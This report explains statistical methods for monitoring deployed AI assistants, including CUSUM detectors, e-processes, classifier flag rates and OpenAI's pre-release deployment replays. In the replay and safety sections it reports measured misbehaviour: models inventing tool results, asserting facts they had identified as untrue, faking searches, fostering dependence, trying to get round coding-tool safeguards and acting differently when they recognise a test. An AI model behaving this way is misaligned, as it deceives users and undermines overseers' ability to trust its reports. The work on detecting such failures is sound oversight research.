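Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 141 answers to the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why. After the decline begins, each answer supplies a fixed average amount of evidence, here 0.0163, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rates before and after the decline. To keep false alarms γ answers apart on average, a detector must collect ln γ of evidence before it raises an alarm. Gary Lorden proved that no detector working only from past answers can beat this delay when false alarms are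 rare, and a CUSUM comes close to it.

That result assumes the operator has guessed the size of the decline correctly. The sum in this example tends to climb only if the true failure rate is above about 5.8%. January's refund fault raises the overall rate to 4.96%, so the detector would probably need more than a month to raise an alarm. A CUSUM set to detect a failure rate of 5% would take about 7,600 answers, or 15 days. The retailer can run both detectors on the same marks.

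A CUSUM is much better than a simple daily limit only when a decline is small and lasting. If the retailer raised an alarm whenever staff found 35 or more bad answers in a day, it would catch a rise to an 8% failure rate on the first full day about four times in five. At a 5% failure rate, the same limit would take about a month on average to raise an alarm, twice as long as the CUSUM set for 5%.

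An LLM judge can supply marks much faster. With the retailer's judge, a rise in bad answers from 4% to 8% raises the share of flagged answers from 6.1% to 9.2%. A CUSUM set to detect that rise needs about 1,270 marks, or two minutes of the assistant's answers. A threshold of ln 10,000 is too low at this volume, because it only keeps false alarms at least 10,000 answers apart on average, which is less than 15 minutes. A threshold of ln 28,000,000 would keep them at least four weeks apart on average and increase the delay to only three and a half minutes. However, the alarm could also go off because the judge had become stricter.

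Having so many marks also makes trivial differences statistically significant. With a million human-quality marks a day, a rise from 4.00% to 4.06% between two days would be significant at the usual 5% level. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raises this problem for hospitals, where staff may doubt the value of pausing a model over a difference too small to affect patients. The operator has to decide how large a decline matters before choosing a detector.

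### Why daily significance tests raise too many alarms

An ordinary significance test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator runs it once. If the retailer tests each day's 500 answers separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 28 healthy days is 1 − 0.95²⁸ = 76%. Testing all the answers collected so far lowers the chance, because successive tests share data, but 20 daily tests still produce a false alarm about a quarter of the time. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) gives an example in which a nominal 10% error rate becomes a real rate of 70% after 500 observations.

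Companies met this problem in A/B tests, where staff watch a dashboard and stop once the result looks significant. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and Pekelis (2015) proposed p-values that remain valid whenever the user decides to stop. Clinical trials often schedule a few analyses in advance instead. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) points out that this is rarely feasible in online experiments. It would be even less suitable for a service that runs indefinitely.

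A confidence sequence is a range for the failure rate that the operator updates after every answer. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one chosen time. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every time:

P(θ is inside Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

θ is the true rate and Cₙ is the range after n answers. The retailer can look as often as it likes and raise an alarm when the whole range lies above its 5% limit. The price is a wider range than an ordinary interval would give from the same answers.

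An e-process achieves the same goal by betting. The retailer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is still 4%. Its money doubles with each bad answer and is multiplied by 0.958 with each acceptable one. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 ≈ 1. A player who makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, however long the game lasts. If the retailer sets its alarm at £20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

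The logarithms of the multipliers are the CUSUM's steps, but unlike the CUSUM, this bet has no floor. If the assistant works well for 28 days and then declines to an 8% failure rate, the retailer will need more than three weeks to win back what it lost while the assistant was working well. Varying the size of the bets according to earlier results reduces the loss. The CUSUM's floor avoids the loss, but it also means that a CUSUM that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. For an assistant that will be in service for years, quick detection after a long healthy period is probably worth an occasional false alarm.

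Li compared such methods for detecting a change in an LLM judge from its marks on a fixed set of answers. On streams with no change, an ordinary test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other, compared with 3% for an e-process. A Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to the CUSUM, also kept false alarms low after calibration on 60 healthy streams. But it detected a mild change in the judge only 8% of the time on the first dataset and 40% on the second, while the e-process detected it 97% and 83% of the time. Li designed the e-process, so an independent comparison would be useful.

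Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, monitored individual answers while a model was still writing them. They used examples with known outcomes to set one fixed limit on a checking model's score. This simple rule was competitive with monitors based on e-processes and flagged wrong mathematical solutions earlier, after about half the steps. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a specialised checking model caught over 90% of one model's wrong solutions, while the writing model's own token probabilities caught about half.

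### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

Valid continuous testing still needs human marks, which are scarce. Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring, the 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that combines a few human marks with many from a judge, builds a confidence sequence on the combined estimate. Before monitoring begins, the operator marks a sample from normal service and calculates an upper bound on the normal error rate. It then tracks a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm rule is:

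lower bound on the running average > upper bound on the normal rate + tolerance

If the retailer's upper bound on its normal rate were 4.3% and it tolerated one extra percentage point, it would raise an alarm once it was confident that the running average exceeded 5.3%.

For the guarantee against false alarms to hold, each step needs at least one human-marked answer, and the marked and unmarked answers must be independent random draws from the same traffic. The baseline sample must also represent normal service, and the human marks must be right. The guarantee holds however bad the judge is and however the traffic changes, although a bad judge makes the alarm slower.

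In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high for a service with a person on call. In a separate check on a question-answering model, they set a 15% limit for the live part of the test, and the observed false-alarm rate stayed below it throughout. A stricter limit would make detection slower.

In the main question-answering test, the harder questions began at step 200. The running average passed the tolerated level 80 steps later, and the alarm came at about step 500. The operator would have waited about 300 steps from the start of the decline, and marked as many answers by hand, even though the researchers had chosen the new questions because they were too hard for the model. In a test on images with increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and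 the method that used only human marks raised one at about step 800. A method that used no human marks never raised an alarm.

Much of the benefit depends on the judge. When the method gave a fixed weight to the scores of the weakest of five judges, the alarm came at step 528, almost the same as with no judge. Adjusting the weight based on recent results brought the alarm forward to step 509 with the same judge. The delay was shortest with GPT-4.1, the strongest judge.

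The running average is a serious drawback for a service that has long worked well. Suppose the retailer's failure rate stays at 4% for 300 days and then jumps to 8%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average since day one doesn't pass 5% until 100 days after the jump. The operator could restart the average every month, but each restart adds a risk of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues chose this criterion to detect persistent decline, but the retailer would do better with a CUSUM for sudden faults.

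### Falling accuracy behind steady scores

Human marking is expensive, so operators would like to use quality scores that need no right answer, such as whether a model's reasoning is coherent or whether it gives the same response when asked twice. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether such scores give early warning of a decline and found that they did not.

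Şenol first compared conversations that kept the model's earlier replies with ones that contained only the user's messages. On 48 short mathematics tasks, keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69%. The main study used 100-turn conversations about matters such as warehouse stock or a budget. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with one exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 of these conversations.

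Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions were no harder. When software replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's other scores when it had the full conversation.

| Score | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
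| Stability: repeated responses resemble each other | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence: successive steps do not contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency: repeated responses give the same final answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |

A model that has lost track of the stock can still reason coherently from the wrong number and produce the same wrong total each time. A dashboard tracking stability would have shown a slight improvement while accuracy collapsed. Consistency fell slowly, and only after most of the accuracy was lost.

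To count as an early warning, a score had to raise an alarm within 33 turns of a planned increase in difficulty and before an alarm based on accuracy. It also had to limit false alarms and work across models. No score met all these criteria. In one of Şenol's two validation models, a rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of 18 conversations with a planned change and in 6 of 12 without one. In the other model, it raised alarms in 16 of 18 conversations with a change and in 3 of 12 without one.

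The main monitor design could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. After Şenol removed that restriction, the coherence alarm came before the accuracy alarm in three of the five GPT-4o-mini conversations where both went off, but in only one of nine such conversations with the other two models. The models tested were far from the strongest available, and even the hardest questions were too easy to be useful for testing Gemma 4 31B, a newer model. Current leading models might keep track of the stock for much longer, but the reason for the failure would still apply to them, because a model's responses can agree with each other and still be false.

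One conversation contains little data, which was part of the trouble. Şenol calculated the smallest fall from 80% accuracy that a single check on 20 turns could detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It was 24 percentage points for one conversation, ten if the operator pooled six conversations at the same turn, and five if it pooled 18. If the operator checked at every turn, falls would have to be larger to be detected as reliably. The retailer can pool easily because it has thousands of conversations a day. If it groups the marks by turn, it can see whether answers get worse as conversations grow longer.

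Şenol's results are evidence against replacing human marks with scores that nobody has checked against right answers. They do not contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose method includes some human marks at every step.

### Gradual declines, seasons and small slices

In Şenol's conversations, accuracy began to fall at the first turn, so the period meant as a baseline already contained the decline. Operators can create the same problem with a moving baseline. Suppose the assistant's failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the retailer compares each week with the average of the previous four. The true gap is always 0.25 points, which is less than the 0.33 points or so that chance typically moves a weekly result from 3,500 checks. The comparison may never raise a justified alarm, even though the failure rate rises from 4% to 9.2% in a year.

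A fixed baseline solves this, but it becomes outdated when the product changes for good reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn or face changing inputs. A sensible compromise is to change the baseline only by explicit decision, after people have checked a fresh sample, and to keep the old one on the chart. The retailer also needs a CUSUM set for a small decline. In this slow decline, a CUSUM set for 8% would tend to climb only from about week 18, when the rate passes 5.8%, while one set for 5% would start to climb at about week five.

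A seasonal change in the mix of questions can hide a decline. In the next table, the assistant's normal error rate is 2% on delivery questions and 4.5% on other questions. Delivery questions make up 20% of the total in October and 50% in December.

| Month | Bad answers on delivery | Bad answers on other topics | Overall | Overall at October's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 2% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
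| December, healthy | 2% | 4.5% | 3.25% | 4.0% |
| December, with a fault | 2% | 6% | 4.0% | 5.2% |

A manager who compared only the overall rates would think the faulty December was normal. The last column removes the effect of the season by weighting each topic's failure rate by its share of October's traffic. This weighting also prevents a false alarm when customers ask about difficult topics more often. For weekly patterns, the retailer can give its detector a separate normal rate for each day.

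The correction works only for differences that the retailer has recorded. If customers ask harder delivery questions in December, the failure rate on those questions will rise even though the assistant has not changed. A carrier's strike could also cause many related failures in one day, but the CUSUM calculation assumes that answers are independent. Sampling 500 answers at random from a million means that few will come from the same conversation, but an event that affects the whole day can still cause many of the sampled answers to fail together.

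For small slices, the delay depends on how bad the fault is. A random sample contains about ten Polish answers a day. If the failure rate in Polish doubled from 4% to 8%, collecting the 565 marks needed for an alarm would take eight weeks. The 40 extra Polish checks a day that the retailer considered for its quality objective would cut that to 11 days.

The refund fault is much easier to find in its own slice, because every answer there is wrong. Suppose the retailer runs a separate CUSUM on refund-period questions, set to detect a rise from 4% to 50%. Each bad answer then adds ln 12.5 = 2.53, so four wrong answers in a row pass the alarm threshold of 9.21. The daily sample contains about five such questions, so the alarm would come within about a day, compared with 15 days for an overall CUSUM set to detect 5%.

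Running many of these detectors brings back some of the false alarms, which take up responders' time. At five marks a day, the average gap between false alarms for one slice is guaranteed to be at least 2,000 days. With 100 such slices, the guarantee falls to an average of one false alarm every 20 days across the whole set, though the real gap would probably be longer.

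## Monitoring safety metrics

The retailer's staff need about 565 marked answers to notice that the support assistant's failure rate has risen from 4% to 8%. Harmful answers are usually much rarer than wrong ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 does serious harm, for example by revealing another customer's address or responding callously to someone who mentions suicide. At a million answers a day, that makes 100 harmful answers daily, but staff who check 500 random answers a day will see one only about every 20 days.

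### What operators count

A safeguard classifier is a model that scores requests or answers for harm and can flag or block them. Its flag rate is one of several safety metrics an operator can track, each with a different denominator.

| Measure | Share of what | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harmful outputs | All answers | An answer reveals another customer's address |
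| Missed refusals | Requests the assistant should refuse | It reads out a neighbour's order history |
| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate requests | It won't tell a customer where her own parcel is |
| Safeguard flags | Answers the classifier has scored | The classifier marks an answer as a privacy breach |
| Unauthorised agent actions | Runs in which the agent could act | It issues a refund without checking identity |
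| Safeguard coverage | All answers sent to customers | An answer goes out with no classifier score |

The rate of harmful answers depends on whether they are divided by all answers or by attempts to get them. If an assistant gives a million answers a day and complies with 20 of 200 requests for somebody else's personal details, only two answers in 100,000 are harmful, but one attempt in ten succeeds. If twice as many people try next month, the harmful share of all answers will double, although the assistant is no worse at refusing.

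Failures to refuse unsafe requests and refusals of harmless ones should be reported together, because an assistant that refuses everything never makes the first kind of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, and the first claim would be much less informative without the second.

Software can compare each action in an agent's log with a list of what the agent is allowed to do. It should count blocked attempts as well as completed actions. If an agent tries to refund £4,000 and a £100 limit blocks it, the retailer loses nothing, but the attempt shows what would happen if the limit stopped working.

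### What a change in the number of flags means

Suppose the retailer's classifier scores every answer, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On a normal day it flags 90 harmful answers and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the total number of flags falls, the assistant may have become safer, fewer customers may be making improper requests, or the classifier may have broken.

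The retailer can distinguish between these explanations using two sets of known test cases. It sends 200 harmful answers that it wrote itself straight to the classifier, and it sends 200 risky requests to the assistant as probes.

| What happened | Harmful answers | Flags | Harmful test answers caught, of 200 | Risky probes answered badly, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 100 | 1,090 | 180 | 20 |
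| Assistant becomes safer | 50 | 1,045 | 180 | 10 |
| Fewer customers make improper requests | 50 | 1,045 | 180 | 20 |
| Classifier fails on half the servers | 100 | 545 | 90 | 20 |
| Assistant gets worse and classifier fails on half the servers | 200 | 590 | 90 | 40 |

In the last row, flags fall by almost half on a day when harm has doubled. A manager who saw only the flag count would probably think harm had fallen. Even when the classifier works, most flags are mistakes, so halving the number of harmful answers lowers the count by only 4%, little more than its ordinary daily variation.

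The harmful test answers have to enter the system just before the classifier. If the retailer only sent the assistant harmful requests, it would refuse most of them and leave the classifier little to catch. The test answers should otherwise take the same route as real ones, across all the servers. The set also needs harmless lookalikes, such as an answer containing the customer's own address, because a classifier that flagged everything would catch all 200 harmful cases. The software should tag every test case to keep it out of the live statistics.

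A simpler check is to compare the number of answers sent with the number the classifier scored. When an overloaded classifier does not reply in time, some systems withhold the answer and others send it unscored. In systems that send it, an outage produces fewer flags and no complaints, but a count of unscored answers would reveal the outage within minutes.

As with its other probes, the retailer needs to add test cases as it learns of new kinds of attack.

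### How many samples a rare event takes

Finding no harmful answers in a random sample is weak evidence of safety unless the sample is large. If a share p of answers is harmful, the chance of seeing none in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, which for small p comes to:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the retailer's million answers a day.

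| Random answers checked, none harmful | Upper bound on the harmful share | Harmful answers a day the bound allows | Time at 500 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 | 1 day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 60 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 600 days |

Detecting an increase takes longer still. If the operator already knows the normal rate p₀ and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₁, the number of random answers is roughly:

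n = (z × √p₀ + 0.84 × √p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a 5% risk of a false alarm, z is 1.645 if the operator tests only for a rise and 1.96 if it tests for a change in either direction. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 then takes about 80,000 answers with the first test and 99,000 with the second. In a sample of 100,000, the retailer would expect ten harmful answers normally and 20 after the doubling, and could raise an alarm at 16.

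At 500 checks a day, collecting those samples would take 160 to 200 days, and customers would receive 16,000 to 20,000 extra harmful answers in that time. This calculation also assumes that the retailer knows the normal rate exactly. If the retailer had to estimate that rate from an earlier period, it would need to check about 235,000 answers from each period.

### Screening with a classifier

The retailer can reduce the work by having staff check the answers the classifier flags. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

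Of the retailer's 1,090 daily flags, 90 are correct, or about 8%. This is too few to treat each flag as a verdict, but the flags are very useful to sample from because harmful answers are more than 800 times as common among them as in the traffic as a whole. If staff check 200 random flags, they will find about 17 harmful answers on a normal day and about 30 if harm doubles. One day's checks would reveal the doubling about nine times in ten, while unscreened sampling would take more than five months to do the same.

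That works only for harm the classifier can detect. Suppose a new version of the assistant starts giving 300 customers a day dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products, which the classifier was not trained to detect. The total number of harmful answers quadruples, but the number flagged hardly changes. Staff therefore also have to check unflagged answers. If they spend their other 300 daily checks on a random sample of unflagged answers, they will find an example of the new problem about once every 11 days on average.

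Suppose instead that the classifier misses only ten harmful answers a day, and staff find none in 28 days of such checks. By the rule of three, the retailer can conclude from the 8,400 clean answers only that fewer than about 360 harmful answers a day get past the classifier. The classifier could therefore be missing four times as much harm as it catches, even though the retailer can estimate the harm caught quite precisely.

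Checking more of the answers that scored just below the flagging threshold would help, because many of the missed cases are probably there. Weighting the results in the usual way would then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Some checks still need to be purely random, because harmful answers that the classifier scored as clearly harmless will not be near the threshold.

Users' reactions can also reveal unfamiliar failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to read users' responses, detect that a model has done something wrong and diagnose what it was. This method doesn't require a list of harms in advance but, like complaints, it depends on the user noticing the failure.

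### OpenAI's figures on mental health

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often people show signs of a mental-health emergency when they use ChatGPT. OpenAI defined in detail three kinds of sensitive conversation and good and bad responses to them, then compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's.

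| What OpenAI looked for | Users in a week | Messages | Fall in undesired responses on live traffic, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall in undesired responses on hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

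The suicide percentage for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the weekly shares of users into about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

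These percentages describe users, not ChatGPT's answers, and a message that shows distress may receive an excellent answer. The reductions do describe the answers, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 60% of the relevant conversations to 21%, or from 10% to 3.5%.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce a measured prevalence of 0.01% even if nobody showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also expected to refine its definitions, so later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones.

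Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That is less agreement than it sounds, because two people who each approved 70% of the responses at random would agree 58% of the time. An automated grader that matched one clinician in 75% of cases would agree with that clinician about as often as another clinician would, and nobody could use such labels to show that the grader was 95% accurate.

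The largest improvements appeared in automated tests. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models did not handle well, and that error rates on them are not representative of ordinary traffic. This put the older model at a disadvantage, because a new model that made as many mistakes overall, but in different conversations, would have scored better on these tests.

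OpenAI's later announcements have mostly concerned tests. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described evaluations that simulate long conversations but gave no new prevalence figures. In September, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a benchmark covering everyday difficulties as well as emergencies, which OpenAI says it developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

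None of these results updates the October 2025 estimates of how many people are affected. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames the gap in public knowledge largely on deliberate secrecy by technology companies. However, OpenAI published some later rates of harmful responses on live traffic in a study about predicting such rates.

### Replaying real conversations before release

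Offline evaluations usually contain hand-picked, difficult prompts, so their failure rates do not show how often users will encounter failures. OpenAI has tried to predict how often users will encounter them by testing new models on a random sample of real conversations. In December 2025, three of its researchers described tests built from production traffic, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the method and results in detail.

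1. Pick users' messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to live traffic and compare.

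The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It used only traffic from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments. The next table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Live rate of the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate of GPT-5.4 |
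|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts it had privately identified as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
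| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results anticipated a threefold rise almost exactly. The forecast for emotional dependence predicted a slight improvement, but the live rate was two and a half times that of the previous model. One possible reason is that each replay tests a single reply in a conversation with an older model, so it would miss any dependence that a new model builds up over many replies. However, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but only in preliminary experiments.

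The live rate for delusional beliefs, 5.2 per 100,000 replies, is about half the October 2025 rate of messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was 10 per 100,000. This ratio is not a reliable estimate of the share of those messages that ChatGPT answered badly, because the two rates come from different models and groups of users, and the delusional beliefs category may include isolated delusions that the October figure left out.

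OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. When a live rate changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases that OpenAI could compare with its existing test, a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. The existing test was right in seven. Three of its six misses were in the extremism category, where it produced no failures in any model and so could not predict a change.

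Replay did less well against the much simpler rule of assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were closer than the rule's in 11 of 20 categories, but they were no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Replay did beat the rule in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. Those categories matter most, but an operator can't know before release which ones they will be.

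The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the live results, then corrected two errors after seeing those results. They acknowledge that this makes the published comparison less rigorous than one using forecasts fixed before launch.

The largest prediction error was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's live conversations through the same model. Any remaining difference from the live rate must come from the test environment, such as tools that behave differently. The environment explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

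Replay also reduces the chance that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. A detector classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of conversations from traditional test sets.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. If the retailer replayed its refund requests with working tools, the new model could pay out real money. OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools. This simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only connections to some services. A separate test had a model try to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this material and 49.5% when the simulator had it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

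According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing Astra and found about half as many serious warning signs as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate of attempts to get around one of the coding tool's safeguards was zero, compared with 5% for Sol. If all 54,000 tasks gave Astra a chance to make such an attempt, the rule of three would put its true rate below about one in 18,000. That bound would apply only to similar tasks.

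Sample size limits both replay and live monitoring. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is harder than counting known ones. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 live conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. By the rule of three, a perfect search would have ruled out any new kind more common than about one in 233,000. They claimed to rule out only those more common than one in 35,000, because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times.

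Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. Forecasts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The retailer could avoid this loss of accuracy by replaying 100,000 of its own recent conversations, with simulated order tools, before switching to a new model. It would still need a grader for each kind of harm. For example, replaying conversations through the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which flattered users, would have produced a sycophancy rate only if someone had thought to measure sycophancy.

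### An alarm on a single answer

Unlike forecasts and rates, the fixed-limit alarm that Schirmer and colleagues tested can stop a dangerous answer partway through. After each step, which may be a word, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, the checking model, or verifier, estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The alarm goes off the first time this estimate drops below the limit.

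To control false alarms, the operator runs the verifier on n examples that it has already labelled as safe and chooses the highest limit that satisfies:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

k is the number of safe examples that would set off the alarm, and ε is the false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate. With 999 safe examples and a tolerance of 5%, at most 49 may set it off. The "+ 1" terms account for the next, unseen answer.

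The method guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most ε on new safe answers, averaged over all the sets of examples the operator might have drawn. An unlucky set could still give a higher rate. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε for a chosen share of possible sets, such as 95%, but it sets the limit lower and so misses more unsafe answers.

Both versions stayed within their false-alarm limits in the experiments, but one of the more complex monitors exceeded its limit at tolerances of 5% and 10% on one model's mathematical solutions. The choice of verifier mattered for harmful content as well as for mathematics. One verifier caught nearly all of the harmful exchanges in a set of the kind it was trained for. The detection rate of Llama Guard, a general-purpose safeguard, never reached 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies.

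The guarantee covers the share of safe answers that the monitor interrupts, not the share of alarms that are wrong. At a tolerance of 5%, the lowest in the experiments, the retailer's monitor could interrupt almost 50,000 harmless answers a day to catch at most 100 harmful ones. A tolerance of 0.1% would reduce the harmless interruptions to about 1,000 a day. By the formula, the retailer would then need at least 999 safe examples, and with exactly 999, none of those examples could set off the alarm.

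An operator can instead limit the share of unsafe answers that the monitor misses. The same calculation then uses unsafe examples, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. Collecting 99 real examples of a rare harm may take months, and examples that staff invent may not resemble real ones. In the mathematical tests, keeping misses low also caused many false alarms.

Either guarantee holds only while live answers resemble the labelled examples, so a new model, a change in customers or a determined attacker can invalidate it. The retailer would have to reset the limit after every major change. If a service displays text as the model writes it, the user will have seen the whole answer before the alarm. For the most dangerous subjects, it would be safer to hold the answer back until the check is complete.

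### An alarm on a rising rate

When the classifier flags a harmful answer, the retailer may have reason to block it or contact the customer. But one flagged answer is not evidence that the assistant is getting worse, because the classifier catches about 90 harmful answers on a normal day.

If staff checked every flag, the retailer could set a second alarm for any day with at least 120 confirmed cases. This alarm would go off by chance about once in two years if the true average stayed at 90 a day and cases were independent. It would go off on the first day if the average doubled to 180, but would take about a week if the average rose only to 108. A CUSUM would work better for smaller rises.

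Real rates are less steady than this calculation assumes. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. System-prompt updates and changes in who was using ChatGPT could both have contributed. An alarm based on a constant normal rate will therefore go off more often than the formula predicts, so the retailer should set its limit from several months of its own daily counts.

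The two alarms also need different evidence. The system can block an answer on a score alone, since a wrong decision only briefly delays one customer. A rising rate may lead the retailer to withdraw a new version from everybody, so staff should first check that a sample of the flags is correct and that the classifier still passes its test cases.

The retailer should act on some events without waiting for a rate to rise. If its agent sends the contents of a customer's order to a stranger, one confirmed case is enough reason to suspend the tool it used, even though it gives almost no information about how often the agent does this.

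## Turning a signal into an alert and a response

One confirmed leak of a customer's order is reason enough to act, but most readings are less clear. The retailer has to decide which of them should wake somebody, which can wait until morning and which only need to be charted. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's Site Reliability Workbook, bases that decision on how fast a fault is using up the error budget. This method works well for outages, but it often reacts late or not at all when the quality of answers declines, so the operator also needs other detectors.

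### Burn-rate alerts

The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the failure rate the objective allows. Under a 99.9% objective over 30 days, a steady failure rate of 0.1% gives a burn rate of 1, and the budget runs out at the end of the period. If 1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days.

Google arrives at its recommended alerting rules by showing why simpler ones fail. An alert for any ten minutes in which at least 0.1% of requests fail could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. Averaging over 36 hours removes most of those alerts and still catches a complete outage in about two minutes, but the alert stays on for a day and a half, long after engineers may have fixed the fault. If the alert instead waits until the failure rate has stayed high for an hour, a total outage would use 140% of the month's error budget before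 anyone was alerted, and an intermittent fault might never raise an alert because each brief recovery resets the timer.

The recommended rules use two windows at once. The long window measures whether the fault has used a meaningful part of the budget. The short window, one-twelfth as long, checks that the fault is still happening, so the alert stops soon after the repair. The alert goes off only when the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both. The threshold comes from the share of the budget that the operator is willing to lose first:

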